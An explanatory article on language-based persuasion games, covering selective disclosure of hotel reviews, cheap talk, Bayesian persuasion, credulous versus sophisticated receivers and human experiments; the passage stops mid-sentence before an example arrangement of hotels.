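# Language-based persuasion games with AI senders

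## The persuasion game and its players

A language-based persuasion game is a simple model of a common situation in which one person knows more than another about a product or a hotel and uses ordinary text to influence the other's decision. Economists have modelled such encounters since the early 1980s, usually with abstract signals or numbers rather than words. *Predicting Decisions in Language Based Persuasion Games* (Apel, Erev and colleagues, 2020) introduced natural language into the game, and later studies have often kept its setting, in which a travel agent tries to sell hotels.

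In one documented round, the agent saw seven reviews of a hotel, each with the score out of ten that a past guest had given it on Booking.com. The scores ran from 7.9 to 10. The guest who gave the 7.9 had booked a double room and found two single beds joined together. The 10 came from a guest who wrote that housekeeping had found a lost earring and left it on the desk, and that the staff had emailed about a friend's forgotten watch almost before anyone noticed it was missing. The agent could send one review to a customer, without its score. It sent the one about the earring, and the customer had a minute to choose between "Hotel" and "Stay at home".

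The agent is the *sender*, the informed player who chooses or writes the message. The customer is the *receiver*, who reads the message and decides. The sender's *private information* is what only she knows, here the other six reviews and all seven scores. Economists call the fact that matters for the receiver's decision, here the hotel's quality, the *state of the world*. Each player's *payoff* is what he or she earns once the receiver has decided. The agent earns the same from every acceptance, whatever the hotel is like, while the customer gains only if the hotel is good enough.

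The agent's and the customer's interests are therefore partly aligned. Both want the customer to accept a good hotel, but only the agent wants him to accept a bad one. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, the customer could safely ignore everything the agent sent him. Here he would lose by ignoring her, because she often has good news, and he would also lose by always following her.

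### What the sender is able to do

Theorists classify such games by what the sender can do. In *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2019) distinguish them by whether the sender's information is verifiable, meaning she can withhold it but not misreport it, and whether she can commit to a way of reporting before she learns the facts.

With neither, the game becomes *cheap talk*. The agent can call any hotel wonderful without penalty, and the customer cannot check. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, who introduced the model in 1982, showed that such talk can still convey some information in a coarser form, such as "good" or "poor" instead of an exact score.

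In a *disclosure* game, the evidence is true and the sender chooses whether to show it. For example, a restaurant may choose not to display its hygiene grade, but it may not display a better grade than it received. If the sender could prove everything she knows, theory predicts that she would reveal even mediocre evidence, because receivers would infer from her silence that the evidence was worse.

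In *Bayesian persuasion*, the sender commits in advance to a rule linking her messages to the truth, and the receiver knows the rule. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor and a judge. The judge believes that 30 percent of defendants are guilty, and she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor decides in advance how to investigate and must by law report the full outcome. The investigation that produces the most convictions incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, that is 30 guilty and 30 innocent people. An incriminating result therefore means an even chance of guilt, so the judge convicts all 60, even though she knows that only 30 of the 100 are guilty.

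The judge in this example makes no mistake, and she knows how and why the prosecutor designed the investigation. His gain depends on commitment. If he could change the report after seeing the result, he would report guilt every time, so his reports would carry no information and the judge would go back to acquitting everyone.

The hotel game is closest to disclosure, because the reviews are real and the agent cannot alter them. She must show exactly one of seven reviews, so she cannot stay silent, but she can influence the customer by choosing which one to show. If she ran out of time, she earned nothing for the round and the customer received the lowest-scoring review. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) gives the example of a furnace salesman who displays a chart on which one particular model has the lower lifetime cost. The chart may be accurate, but the buyer still has to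 wonder which other charts the salesman could have shown. Showing only the favourable part of the true evidence is called *selective disclosure*.

Two formal models resemble the hotel game. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) studies a sender who holds N true pieces of evidence and may show up to K of them. When K equals N, she can show everything, so she can be selective only by concealing evidence. When N is much larger than K, she can choose among the pieces, and concealment almost disappears because she nearly always has something favourable to show. The hotel game has N = 7 and K = 1. In *Communicating with Anecdotes* (Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues, 2022), the sender passes on exactly one true item out of many, as the travel agent does. But that sender also cares whether the receiver's action suits the true state, while the agent cares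 only whether the customer accepts.

In both models, the receiver also knows how many items the sender had to choose from, but the customers in the hotel experiment did not. They learned from their instructions that the agent would earn a point whenever they chose the hotel, that she had "some information", and that she would send a verbal estimation of the hotel's quality, but not that her message was one review out of seven.

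The agent also doesn't commit to a rule for choosing reviews. She sees them first and then picks whichever suits her. Playing ten rounds with the same customer gives her some reason to protect her reputation, but this constrains her less than a binding rule that the customer knows.

### Two versions of the hotel game

The experiments use two sets of payoffs. Apel and colleagues had people play both roles. In *Human Choice Prediction in Language-based Persuasion Games*, Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2023) replaced the human agent with programs and simplified the customer's payoffs.

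| | First version (Apel and colleagues) | Second version (Shapira and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | A person | A program following a fixed rule |
| Receiver's payoff for accepting | One of the hotel's seven scores, drawn at random, minus 8 | 1 if the hotel is good, 0 if it is bad |
| Receiver's payoff for declining | 0 | 1 if the hotel is bad, 0 if it is good |
| Sender's payoff | 1 for each acceptance | 1 for each acceptance |
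| Length | 10 rounds with the same partner, a new hotel each time | 10 rounds with the same program, a new hotel each time |

In the first version, a customer who accepts a hotel earns its score minus 8 points. One of the ten hotels in the main set had the scores 3.3, 3.3, 6.3, 7.9, 8.3, 8.3 and 9.2, which average 6.66. A customer who accepts it loses 1.34 points on average, although three of the seven possible draws would leave him slightly ahead. The average score across all ten hotels is 8.01, so a customer who accepts everything ends up close to zero. Six of the hotels average above 8. A customer who accepted only those six would expect to earn about 5.9 points over the ten rounds, which is the most that good information could be worth to him. The agent would then collect 6 points instead of 10, so their interests conflict only over the other four hotels.

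In the second version, a hotel is *good* if its seven scores average at least 8, and bad otherwise. Shapira and colleagues based this threshold on what Booking.com considers a good hotel, and did not tell the receiver about it. The variable *q* is 1 for a good hotel and 0 for a bad one, and *a* is 1 if the receiver accepts and 0 if he declines. The receiver earns 1 if *a* = *q* and 0 otherwise, while the sender earns *a*.

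The two scoring rules treat mistakes differently, which matters for any comparison of results. One hotel in the first experiment averaged 7.97. Under the first set of rules, a customer who accepts it loses 0.03 points. Under the second set it would count as a bad hotel, and the customer would lose a full point, the same as for accepting the worst hotel in the set, which averaged 4.17. The games also differ in feedback. After each round of the first game, both players see the randomly drawn score, but a single draw can mislead. One hotel averaging 8.94 had a 6.3 among its scores. In the second game, receivers can tell from the payoff whether the hotel was good. This should make it easier for them to discover that an agent has been overselling, though they still have to work out how she does it.

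These games have become a topic in AI because programs have replaced human agents. A person in the first experiment had up to two minutes to pick a review for a single customer. A program can pick for any number of customers with almost no extra effort, and Shapira and colleagues used twelve simple ones to record 87,000 decisions by 245 people. A program can also treat each customer differently. Some of the twelve did this crudely, for instance by choosing a review based on whether the customer had accepted the previous offer. Recorded decisions can also be used to train an artificial agent, such as the one Raifer and colleagues built in 2022, which predicts how the customer will respond to a candidate review and is designed to get as many acceptances as possible. Language models can now write the pitch as well.

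### What text adds

In most economic models, the wording of a message makes no difference, because all the information lies in when the sender sends which message. *Can LLMs Replace Economic Choice Prediction Labs?* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two messages called "good" and "bad". Renaming them *m*₁ and *m*₂ would not change the analysis, provided the sender used them on the same occasions.

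A hotel review is harder to handle, partly because it is vague. In the round with the earring, the guest who gave 7.9 called the place a great hotel, spotless, with very helpful staff, before getting to the beds. A guest who gave 9.6 wrote that the room was fairly small and that they could hear the person next door. A customer who sees only the texts could easily rank these two in the wrong order, which matters when the price is 8 points. Apel and colleagues cite older research in which people interpreted the same verbal expression differently. They add that words can carry information that a number leaves out, and that vagueness may tempt senders to exaggerate.

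Text also has a tone. To analyse the reviews, Apel and colleagues had three graduate students sort the positive and negative words by strength. "Nice" and "friendly" went into the mildest positive group, "great" and "impressive" into the middle one, and "stunning" and "superb" into the strongest. Two guests with the same opinion of a hotel may differ in how freely they use the strongest words.

An agent who chooses a review also chooses which features of the hotel the customer reads about. One hotel in Barcelona had scores from 5.8 to 10. The guest who gave 5.8 complained that the rooftop pool was very small and that the corridor smelled of paint. The guest who gave 10 praised the spa and the spectacular views from the terrace on the same roof. Besides passing on a higher opinion, an agent who sends the second review draws the customer's attention to the view and away from the pool, which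 she could not do by sending only a number.

Some of this is *framing*, wording that changes the receiver's belief without adding evidence about the state of the world. Framing is hard to isolate in the hotel game because past guests wrote the reviews and the agent can only choose among them. Warmer reviews usually have higher scores, so a customer who responds to warmth is also responding to evidence. A sender who writes her own text can change the warmth without changing the evidence.

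### Sophisticated and non-sophisticated receivers

Everything so far has concerned what the sender can do. How much harm she can do with it depends on how the receiver reads.

A *non-sophisticated* receiver, also called naive or credulous in the literature, takes a message at face value and does not correct for how the sender selected or wrote it. He reads about the earring and concludes that this is what staying at the hotel is like. A *sophisticated* receiver knows the sender's strategy and draws the correct inference from each message.

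The correct inference from a review can change completely with the sender's strategy, as two of the programs in the second hotel game show. The greedy sender always shows the most favourable review, whatever the hotel's quality. A receiver who knows this learns from the earring story that at least one guest in seven was delighted, and that no guest was more so. The honest sender shows the best review of a good hotel and the worst review of a bad one. If she sends the same story, it almost proves that the hotel is good, because the least satisfied guest of a bad hotel would be very unlikely to write it. A non-sophisticated receiver believes the review whoever sends it, so he does well with the honest sender and badly with the greedy one.

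Real readers are often only partly sophisticated. In the experiment by Farina and colleagues, the evidence was lettered balls drawn from an urn of unknown colour, and A was the most favourable letter. Receivers who saw an A put the chance that the urn was the favourable colour at 82 percent on average when the sender had only one ball to show, and at 64 percent when she had picked it from fifty. They clearly understood that the sender was selecting evidence, but they corrected for it too little. Across all messages in the treatments where the sender showed one ball, guesses were about 17 points lower when she had fifty balls to choose from than when she had one. The best response to these senders would have been about 26 points lower.

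Evidence suggests that people can be non-sophisticated without being stupid. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) asked people to estimate the average of six random numbers. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computer then showed the numbers that agreed with the guess and could leave out ones that did not. Participants knew this procedure and had to pass a test on it before starting, yet many averaged the numbers on the screen as if there were no others. For 60 percent of participants, the most typical answer either corrected fully for the missing numbers or ignored them altogether.

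Enke then compared two treatments in which anyone who had guessed high could be certain that every missing number was a 70, so the correction was equally easy in both. The visible numbers were awkward to average in one treatment (104, 114, 128 and so on) and identical in the other. More people forgot the missing numbers when the arithmetic was awkward. In another treatment, a short on-screen reminder to think about the numbers one does not see cut the neglect by about half. Since a reminder cannot make people more intelligent, the missing numbers had apparently never come to mind for many participants.

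The label therefore describes how a person reads a message in a particular setting, and the same person may be sophisticated in one setting and credulous in another. A customer in the first hotel game has a minute or less, must interpret a text, and is not told that six other reviews exist. Enke's results suggest that customers there would often take the review at face value, probably more often than participants in an experiment with lettered balls and published odds would take a message at face value.

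## How a credulous reader is misled by true reviews

A customer can make a bad decision without believing any false statements. A small calculation shows how, using a simplified hotel game in which each review is either positive or negative. It assumes the customer knows how often good and bad hotels receive each kind.

### One positive review out of seven

Suppose half of all hotels are good. A guest of a good hotel writes a positive review with probability 0.8 and a guest of a bad hotel with probability 0.3, independently of other guests. The receiver gains 1 point by accepting a good hotel, loses 1.5 by accepting a bad one, and gets 0 by declining. If he thinks the hotel is good with probability *p*, his expected gain from accepting is *p* − 1.5(1 − *p*), or 2.5*p* − 1.5, so he should accept only if *p* is above 0.6. Before he reads any reviews, *p* is 0.5, so he would decline.

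Now he reads one review picked at random, and it is positive. Out of 200 hotels, 100 good and 100 bad, a random pick would be positive for 80 of the good ones and 30 of the bad ones. The chance that this hotel is good is therefore 80/110, or 73 percent, and he should accept.

A greedy sender looks through all seven reviews and shows a positive one if there is one, rather than picking at random. She has none to show only when all seven are negative, which happens to a bad hotel with probability 0.7⁷, or about 8 percent, and to a good hotel almost never (0.2⁷ is about 1 in 78,000). She can therefore show a positive review for practically all of the 100 good hotels and about 92 of the 100 bad ones. The chance that a hotel with a positive review is good is now about 100/192, or 52 percent.

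The credulous receiver treats her review as a random one, so she puts the chance that the hotel is good at 73 percent and accepts, while the sophisticated receiver puts it at 52 percent and declines. Both know how many hotels are good and how guests write, and both calculate correctly. They differ over how often good and bad hotels would lead to this message. The figure for bad hotels matters most, and the credulous receiver uses 30 percent when the correct figure is 92 percent.

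He is also too optimistic after a negative review. A greedy sender shows a negative review only when all seven are negative, so the hotel is almost certainly bad. He treats the review as the opinion of one unhappy guest and still gives the hotel a 22 percent chance of being good. Across all 200 hotels, he gives an average chance of 71 percent, although only half of the hotels are good. A receiver who interprets messages correctly can misjudge a particular hotel, but he can't be too optimistic on average.

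The size of the mistake depends on how many reviews the sender can choose from. The credulous receiver's belief is 73 percent in every row of this table.

| Reviews to choose from | Good hotels with a positive review | Bad hotels with a positive review | Correct belief after a positive review | Sophisticated receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 30% | 73% | Accepts |
| 2 | 96% | 51% | 65% | Accepts |
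| 3 | 99% | 66% | 60.2% | Accepts, barely |
| 4 | 99.8% | 76% | 57% | Declines |
| 7 | Nearly 100% | 92% | 52% | Declines |
| 20 | Nearly 100% | 99.9% | 50% | Declines |

When the sender has only one review, it has no choice about what to show, and believing the review does no harm. With two or three, the credulous receiver is overconfident but still makes the right decision. With four or more, he accepts when he should decline, and with twenty, a positive review is almost useless to him because nearly any hotel has at least one happy guest. The text he reads could be the same in all these cases, so to decide correctly he needs to know or guess how many reviews the sender chose from.

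### Why scepticism should bring out the truth

Part of the problem is that the sender shows only one review. Suppose instead that she may show as many of the seven as she likes, and that the receiver knows there are seven. If he saw all of them, five positive reviews and two negative ones would justify a belief of 92 percent, and he would accept. Four positive reviews and three negative ones would justify a belief of 54 percent, and he would decline.

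A sender has seven reviews, four of them positive, and would like to hide the three negative ones. If she shows only the four, a credulous receiver ignores the missing reviews and is 98 percent confident that the product is good. A sceptical receiver reasons that she would have shown a fifth positive review if she had one, so the missing three must be negative. He is 54 percent confident, the same as if she had shown all seven, so she gains nothing by hiding them.

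Economists call the general result *unravelling*. Restaurants with the best hygiene grade, for instance, will post it. Customers then know that a restaurant without a posted grade is not among the best. This gives restaurants with the second-best grade a reason to post theirs, and so on until only the worst don't post a grade.

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom both published versions of the argument in 1981. In Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, a salesman has N pieces of data about a product and earns more the more the buyer buys. He may conceal any of the data or be vague about it, but may not misreport it. Because he can always reveal everything, any other report he chooses must leave the buyer with an estimate of quality at least as high as full disclosure would. The estimate is therefore never too low. A buyer who interprets reports correctly also can't overestimate quality on average,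 so the estimate must be right every time.

This needs strong assumptions. Evidence must be verifiable and free to send, and the buyer must know that the salesman always wants to sell more. The buyer must also be able to tell when something is missing. Milgrom points out that the model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", and suggests relaxing this by making N random and unverifiable. Finally, the buyer must draw the sceptical conclusion. The hotel experiment departs from these conditions in at least two ways, because the agent could send only one review and the customers did not know about the other six.

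Milgrom also analyses a buyer who can take in only *k* of the N observations. In one equilibrium (a set of strategies in which neither side gains by changing its own), the salesman reports the *k* most favourable, and the buyer assumes that none of the others is better than the worst one reported. With *k* = 1 and N = 7, this is the greedy sender facing the sophisticated receiver. The receiver's scepticism keeps him from believing too much, but even a perfect reader loses the information in the six reviews he never sees.

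### Why cheap talk loses its content

Scepticism helps the receiver less when the sender can say anything. A version of Crawford and Sobel's model with hotel scores shows how much information still reaches the receiver. Suppose a hotel's true score is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. The receiver wants to guess it exactly, while the sender wants the guess to be 1 point too high.

The sender and the reader cannot rely on exact scores, because she wants him to guess 1 point too high. If he believed her, she would claim a 7 for a hotel that scores 6. He would learn to subtract 1, and she would then claim an 8. But two words can work. If she calls hotels below 3 "poor" and the rest "good" on a scale of 0 to 10, he guesses the middle of each range, 1.5 or 6.5. When a hotel scores exactly 3, she wants him to guess 4, which is equally far from both, so she has no reason to switch words.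 When a hotel scores 2, she wants him to guess 3, which is closer to 1.5, so she admits that the hotel is poor.

The boundary between the words lies at 5 − 2*b*, where *b* is the number of points by which she wants him to overestimate. If she wants his guess to be 2 points too high, the boundary falls to 1. At *b* = 2.5 it reaches zero and every hotel is "good", so the word carries no information and he guesses 5 whatever she says.

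The receiver in this model knows what the words mean, so he loses detail but does not overestimate on average. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) describes the sender's incentive to deceive as self-defeating. The travel agent has a more extreme incentive than this sender, because she wants customers to accept every hotel. She would have reason to use any persuasive phrase for good and bad hotels alike, so sophisticated customers would soon ignore it.

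### What commitment buys

In the review example, a greedy sender sells nothing to a sophisticated receiver. Her positive reviews justify a belief of only 52 percent, and he needs 60 percent to buy. She could do much better if she could commit to being less greedy.

Suppose the sender knows which 100 of 200 hotels are good. She promises to show a positive review for every good hotel and for two in three bad ones, and a negative review for the rest. If the receiver knows she will keep this promise, he can infer that a hotel with a positive review has a 60 percent chance of being good, because about 67 bad hotels get one along with the 100 good ones. That is just enough for him to accept. (At exactly 60 percent he is indifferent, but she can make him prefer to accept by showing positive reviews for slightly fewer bad hotels.) She sells about 167 of the 200 hotels.

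The prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow gains in the same way. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) gives a compact statement of a general method for finding the most a sender can obtain. A correct receiver's beliefs must average to his starting belief. Here, five sixths of hotels get a belief of 60 percent and one sixth get zero, which averages to 50. Within that limit, a sender who can commit to any rule can spread his beliefs as she likes. One plots her payoff against his belief and draws the lowest curve that lies on or above the plot and never bends upwards. The height of the curve at his starting belief is her best possible payoff. In the hotel case, her payoff jumps from 0 to 1 at a belief of 60 percent, so the curve is a straight line from zero up to that point and flat afterwards. At 50 percent its height is 0.5/0.6, or five sixths, which is the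 share of hotels she sells.

Whether commitment helps the receiver depends on what the sender could have done without it. A binding rule can make unverifiable claims informative, but it can also let a sender with verifiable evidence withhold information that unravelling would have forced her to reveal. Fréchette and colleagues tested these opposite predictions in one experiment and found that participants responded to commitment in the predicted directions, though not all of them behaved as the theory says.

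Commitment can also be incomplete. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026), the sender publicly commits to one experiment but can then run more in private and show only the results she likes. If the receiver is unsure enough how many more she can run, and the sender would be tempted to run them, she can't get the full benefit of commitment in any equilibrium. The receiver's uncertainty resembles a customer's uncertainty about how many reviews an agent has read. Similarly, a program that picks reviews by a fixed rule can't depart from that rule, but this doesn't make it more credible to a customer who doesn't know the rule.

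### Which inference fails

The receivers in all of these results know the sender's strategy and reason correctly from it. Economists have proposed several models of readers who don't, and the models differ in what the reader gets wrong.

Kartik and colleagues add readers who take messages literally. Their sender addresses an audience, as a stock analyst does, and cares about its average response. Suppose half of the audience is credulous, and she wants the average response to be 1 point above a hotel's true score of 6. She claims the score is 8. The sophisticated half know that she always adds 2, so they subtract it and arrive at 6. The credulous half believe 8, so the average response is the 7 she wanted.

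If only a tenth of the audience is credulous, the sender has to claim a 16 to get the same average. In general she exaggerates by *b*/α, where *b* is her bias and α is the credulous share, so each credulous reader is misled more when there are fewer of them. This result holds only on a scale without a maximum, and hotel scores have one. On a scale with a maximum, the sender's messages reveal the truth exactly only up to some point below it.

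Here the credulous reader takes a message literally and fails to infer what it means given how senders use it. Sophisticated readers lose nothing by the exaggeration and may even gain. *Naive audience and communication bias* (Ottaviani and Squintani, 2006) finds that communication is more precise when the receiver may be naive than when the receiver is certain to be strategic. A reader who knows the size of an exaggeration can correct for it, but in the best-of-seven case he can't reconstruct the six missing reviews.

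*Cursed Equilibrium* (Eyster and Rabin, 2005) instead models players who correctly predict how often other people take each action but underestimate how much those actions depend on what the other people know. The parameter χ (chi) measures this error, from 0, where a player reasons correctly, to 1, where he sees no connection between other people's actions and what they know.

In their example, a used car is on sale for $1,000. It is equally likely to be a lemon, worth nothing to anyone, or a good car, worth $3,000 to the buyer and $2,000 to the seller. Only the seller knows which. A correct buyer realizes that the seller would sell only a lemon at this price, and refuses. A buyer with curse χ thinks the car on offer is good with probability χ/2, so he values it at $1,500χ. He buys if χ is above two thirds, and always gets a lemon. The same mistake prevents unravelling, because a cursed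 voter does not conclude the worst about a politician who stays silent, so even politicians with fairly harmless secrets can keep them.

How a cursed receiver responds to the seven reviews depends on how one describes the sender's action. If her action is "send a positive review", a fully cursed receiver thinks she does this equally often for good and bad hotels, so he still puts the chance that the hotel is good at 50 percent and declines. If her action is "send review number three", he thinks she chose the number without regard to what the reviews said. He then treats the review as a random one, raises that chance to 73 percent and accepts. This second description seems closer to what a credulous reader does, and under it a receiver needs a χ of only about 0.52 to accept. Eyster and Rabin acknowledge as a weakness that their predictions can depend on such reformulations.

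The evidence for the model is fairly broad, though uneven. In all but one of the experiments analysed, any χ between 0 and 0.6 fitted the data better than correct reasoning did. But data on mock juries gave the model little support. In three-person juries that needed a unanimous verdict, participants erred in the opposite direction to what cursedness predicts.

A reader can also be misled when he has all the evidence. In *Using Models to Persuade* (2021), Joshua Schwartzstein and Adi Sunderam study a persuader who offers an interpretation of facts that the receiver already knows. The receiver adopts the new interpretation if it fits the facts better than the one he started with.

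Suppose a customer can see all seven reviews, with their dates, and the four oldest are negative and the three newest are positive. If the hotel has stayed the same throughout, the reviews imply only an 11 percent chance that it is good. The agent suggests that new management took over after the fourth review. If the old and new hotels are each equally likely to be good or bad, the observed sequence is about nine times as probable under this story as it is if nothing changed. A customer who accepts the story counts only the last three reviews, and their belief that the hotel is now good rises to 95 percent.

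The story may be true, but the customer is wrong to judge it only by how well it fits the reviews. The agent chose it after seeing them and would have told a different story about a different sequence. A flexible enough storyteller can nearly always find a break in the sequence where the story needs one. The customer fails to consider that a good fit is weaker evidence when an interested party picked the explanation. No evidence about the hotel is hidden here, so forcing the agent to show every review would not solve the problem.

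All of these mistakes differ from being bad at probability. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) collects several models of people who depart from Bayes' rule, for instance by moving too little from their initial belief or by giving new evidence too much weight. One of these, Grether's model, raises the strength of the evidence to a power β, with β = 1 for correct updating. A receiver who understood the greedy sender's strategy would need a β of about 11 to arrive at the credulous 73 percent instead of the correct 52 percent. It is much more plausible that he never thought about how she chose the review than that he overreacted so extremely.

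### Do people treat silence as bad news?

Unravelling depends on receivers assuming the worst when evidence is missing. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested whether people do this. In each round, a computer drew a whole number from 1 to 5, all equally likely, and showed it to the sender. She could report it truthfully or say nothing. The receiver then guessed the number, in steps of a half. He earned more for a closer guess, and she earned more for a higher one. The instructions told receivers that a blank message meant the sender had chosen not to report.

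If everyone reasons correctly, senders report every number from 2 upwards, and receivers guess 1 when the sender reports nothing. In the main sessions, 324 participants played 45 rounds each with changing partners. One group kept the same role throughout and got no feedback after each round. A second group also got no feedback but swapped roles at random. A third group swapped roles and, after every round, saw the true number, the guess and their own payoff.

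Senders with a 4 or a 5 reported it about 95 percent of the time, but senders with a 2 reported it only 44.5 percent of the time. Receivers treated silence as bad news, but they still overestimated the numbers that senders withheld.

| | Fixed roles, no feedback | Changing roles, no feedback | Changing roles, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 114 | 120 | 90 |
| Senders reporting a 2 | 42% | 43% | 50% |
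| Average unreported number | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |
| Average guess after silence | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |
| Overestimate, all rounds | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Overestimate, last 15 rounds | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.03 |

Without feedback, a sender who held a 2 did better by hiding it, because receivers who saw a blank message guessed more than 2 on average. When Jin and colleagues questioned participants afterwards, senders' estimates of the average guess were accurate without feedback, but receivers thought that only about 27 percent of senders with a 2 had reported it, so they had imagined too many 2s behind the blank messages. Experience as a sender did not help much. The group that swapped roles without feedback guessed no better than the group with fixed roles, and many people who hid low numbers in one round failed to suspect others of doing so in the next.

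Feedback after each round helped, but slowly. Receivers who got it overestimated unreported numbers by 0.30 in the first 15 rounds and by 0.29 in the next 15, and the error practically disappeared only in the last 15. Those who learned that they had guessed too high lowered their guess the next time a sender reported nothing, which seems to explain the improvement. They did not necessarily come to understand the senders, since this group still underestimated how often senders reported a 2, by 18 percentage points.

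General information about senders had no measurable effect on receivers' guesses. After round 45, participants in the two groups with changing roles saw how often people in their session had reported each number, and then played five more rounds. In the group without feedback, the average guess after silence went from 2.13 to 2.17, when the correct figure was about 1.6. Seeing their own mistakes one at a time helped receivers more than these statistics did, even though the statistics in principle contained the whole answer.

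To check whether receivers were simply not trying, Jin and colleagues also multiplied the payoffs by ten for one extra decision, but receivers' percentage losses stayed about the same. The overestimate also appeared in sessions with numbers from 1 to 10, and among 212 participants at another university, where it averaged 0.45. Another test examined whether receivers guessed high out of kindness, since low guesses cost the sender money. When 26 participants played against a computer instead of a human sender, their guesses rose slightly rather than falling. This is only weak evidence against kindness as the explanation, because so few people took part.

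A customer in the hotel experiment has a harder task than these receivers, who saw a blank space and knew that someone had chosen to leave it blank. The customer sees a complete and apparently helpful review. He gets feedback for only ten rounds, and in Jin and colleagues' much simpler game, receivers with feedback were still overestimating after thirty rounds.

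## The hotel experiment with people on both sides

Apel and colleagues recorded 509 complete hotel games between strangers, in which one player tried to sell ten hotels to the other. They recruited the players on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for short online tasks, paired them at random and gave each player one role for all ten rounds. Everyone received $2.50 for about 15 minutes and had a chance of a $1 bonus. The probability of getting the bonus was the player's points divided by the most that player could have earned.

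Each acceptance raised a sender's chance of the bonus by ten percentage points, so it was worth ten cents. Receivers had less at stake. They started with 18.2 points, and if these counted towards the bonus, as the instructions imply, each further point was worth at most five or six cents. A receiver who accepted exactly the right hotels would have earned at most about 32 cents more than one who declined everything. Receivers therefore had little financial reason to think hard about a review, although raising the stakes tenfold made little difference to receivers in Jin and colleagues' experiment.

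Many recruits never played. The instructions asked them to type a nonsense word into a comment box, and 34 percent of the 3,548 people recruited for the main set of games failed to do so. Others dropped out or had a partner who did, which left 558 pairs. Apel and colleagues then removed 67 pairs in which a player quit or missed nearly every deadline. They had also shown each receiver four reviews after the last round and asked which two he had read during the game. Dropping pairs whose receiver made more than one mistake or skipped the question left 408 pairs. A second set of games, with ten other hotels, went from 1,504 recruits to 101 pairs in much the same way. This set was meant to test models that predict decisions, so each new hotel had scores similar to those of a hotel in the main set.

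Only 23 percent of the recruits for the main set ended up in the data. Removing people who click without reading makes sense in a study of text, but those who remained were probably more attentive than most people who skim a recommendation. The data may also include some random decisions. Receivers had 60 seconds in the first two rounds and 40 after that, and the program chose at random for anyone who ran out of time. The 408 pairs contribute 4,080 decisions, exactly ten each, so any such random choices were not removed.

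### What the receivers accepted

Receivers in the main set accepted an average of 7.18 of the ten hotels, with a standard deviation of 1.52, and 95.3 percent accepted at least five. A receiver who knew every hotel's average score would have accepted six.

Receivers' losses depend on which hotels they accepted, so the difference between 7.18 and 6 doesn't show how much they lost. A receiver who accepted the six good hotels and the one averaging 7.97 would lose only 0.03 points on the seventh. If the seventh was instead the hotel averaging 4.17, he would lose 3.83 points, about two thirds of what he could gain from the other six.

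Apel and colleagues find the high acceptance rate unsurprising, since seven of the ten hotels had average and median scores above 8 or very close to it. They also connect it to *probability matching*, the tendency to choose an option about as often as it turns out to be the better choice. Of the ten hotels' 70 scores, 44 were above 8, so accepting was the better choice 63 percent of the time. Probability matching therefore explains only part of the result, because a receiver who matched that rate would accept 6.3 hotels on average.

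Receivers learned something from the texts. They accepted more often when the score behind a review was higher, even though they never saw the score.

Acceptance fell moderately over the ten rounds. Apel and colleagues suggest that receivers may have become better at judging hotels from reviews, or may have come to trust the sender less. The hotels came in a random order, so later hotels were no worse on average. Senders also exaggerated more in later rounds, which should have meant higher-scoring reviews, and receivers generally accepted hotels more often when the reviews scored higher. Since acceptance fell anyway, receivers must have become harder to convince with a review of a given quality. After each round, they saw a score drawn from the hotel's seven and could compare it with the review, which gave them reason to be more skeptical.

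Receivers were also less likely to accept a hotel after a high score in the previous round, and more likely after a low one. Apel and colleagues suggest that receivers who had lost points wanted to make up for them. But some of this pattern would appear even if receivers ignored the previous round. Each pair saw each hotel once, so a high score usually meant that a good hotel had already been used. The remaining nine hotels had an average score of 7.82 after the best hotel was shown and 8.44 after the worst.

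### How far senders exaggerated

A sender who shows a 9.6 review exaggerates a lot if the hotel averages 7.4 and hardly at all if it averages 9.5. Apel and colleagues therefore measured exaggeration as a share of the room the sender had:

exaggeration = (score of the review shown − score closest to the hotel's average) / (hotel's highest score − score closest to the hotel's average)

One hotel had review scores of 5, 5.8, 7.1, 7.5, 8.3, 8.8 and 9.6, with an average of 7.44. The score closest to the average was 7.5, so the sender could exaggerate by up to 2.1 points by showing the 9.6 review. If she showed the 8.8 review, she exaggerated by 1.3 of those 2.1 points, or 0.62. The 9.6 review counted as 1 and the 7.5 review as 0. Reviews below 7.5 gave negative numbers, down to −1.19 for the lowest.

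The measure doesn't show how much harm an exaggeration could do. For the best hotel in the set, which averaged 9.77, a sender who showed a 10 instead of a 9.6 scored the full 1, although any of the hotel's reviews would have been good advice for the customer. She would score the same 1 for showing the 9.2 review of the hotel averaging 6.66.

Average exaggeration rose as the game went on. Senders may have learned that exaggerating worked, or they may have cared less about their reputation with fewer rounds left to benefit from it. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because every game had ten rounds and both players knew it.

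Senders also used a larger share of their room to exaggerate when they had more of it. Apel and colleagues conclude that senders take advantage of the opportunity, but hotel quality could also explain this. The four hotels averaging below 8 left room for 1.7 to 2.9 points of exaggeration, while the four best left room for 1.2 or less. A sender with a poor hotel needs a flattering review to sell it, whereas a sender with an excellent one can pick almost any review. Senders might therefore exaggerate more because the hotel is worse rather than because its scores are more spread out.

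### An equilibrium in which nine hotels sell

Apel and colleagues examined whether a sender who exaggerates this much depends on credulous customers, using a simplified game without text or history. The sender decides for all ten hotels at once which of each hotel's own seven scores to send. The receiver sees only that score and bases his decision on it alone. In equilibrium, he responds correctly to how she assigns scores to hotels.

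Suppose she sends 9.2 for several different hotels. He can't tell them apart, so he should accept a 9.2 if those hotels average more than 8 between them. This allows her to sell a poor hotel by grouping it with better ones. In the main set, she can arrange the hotels like this:

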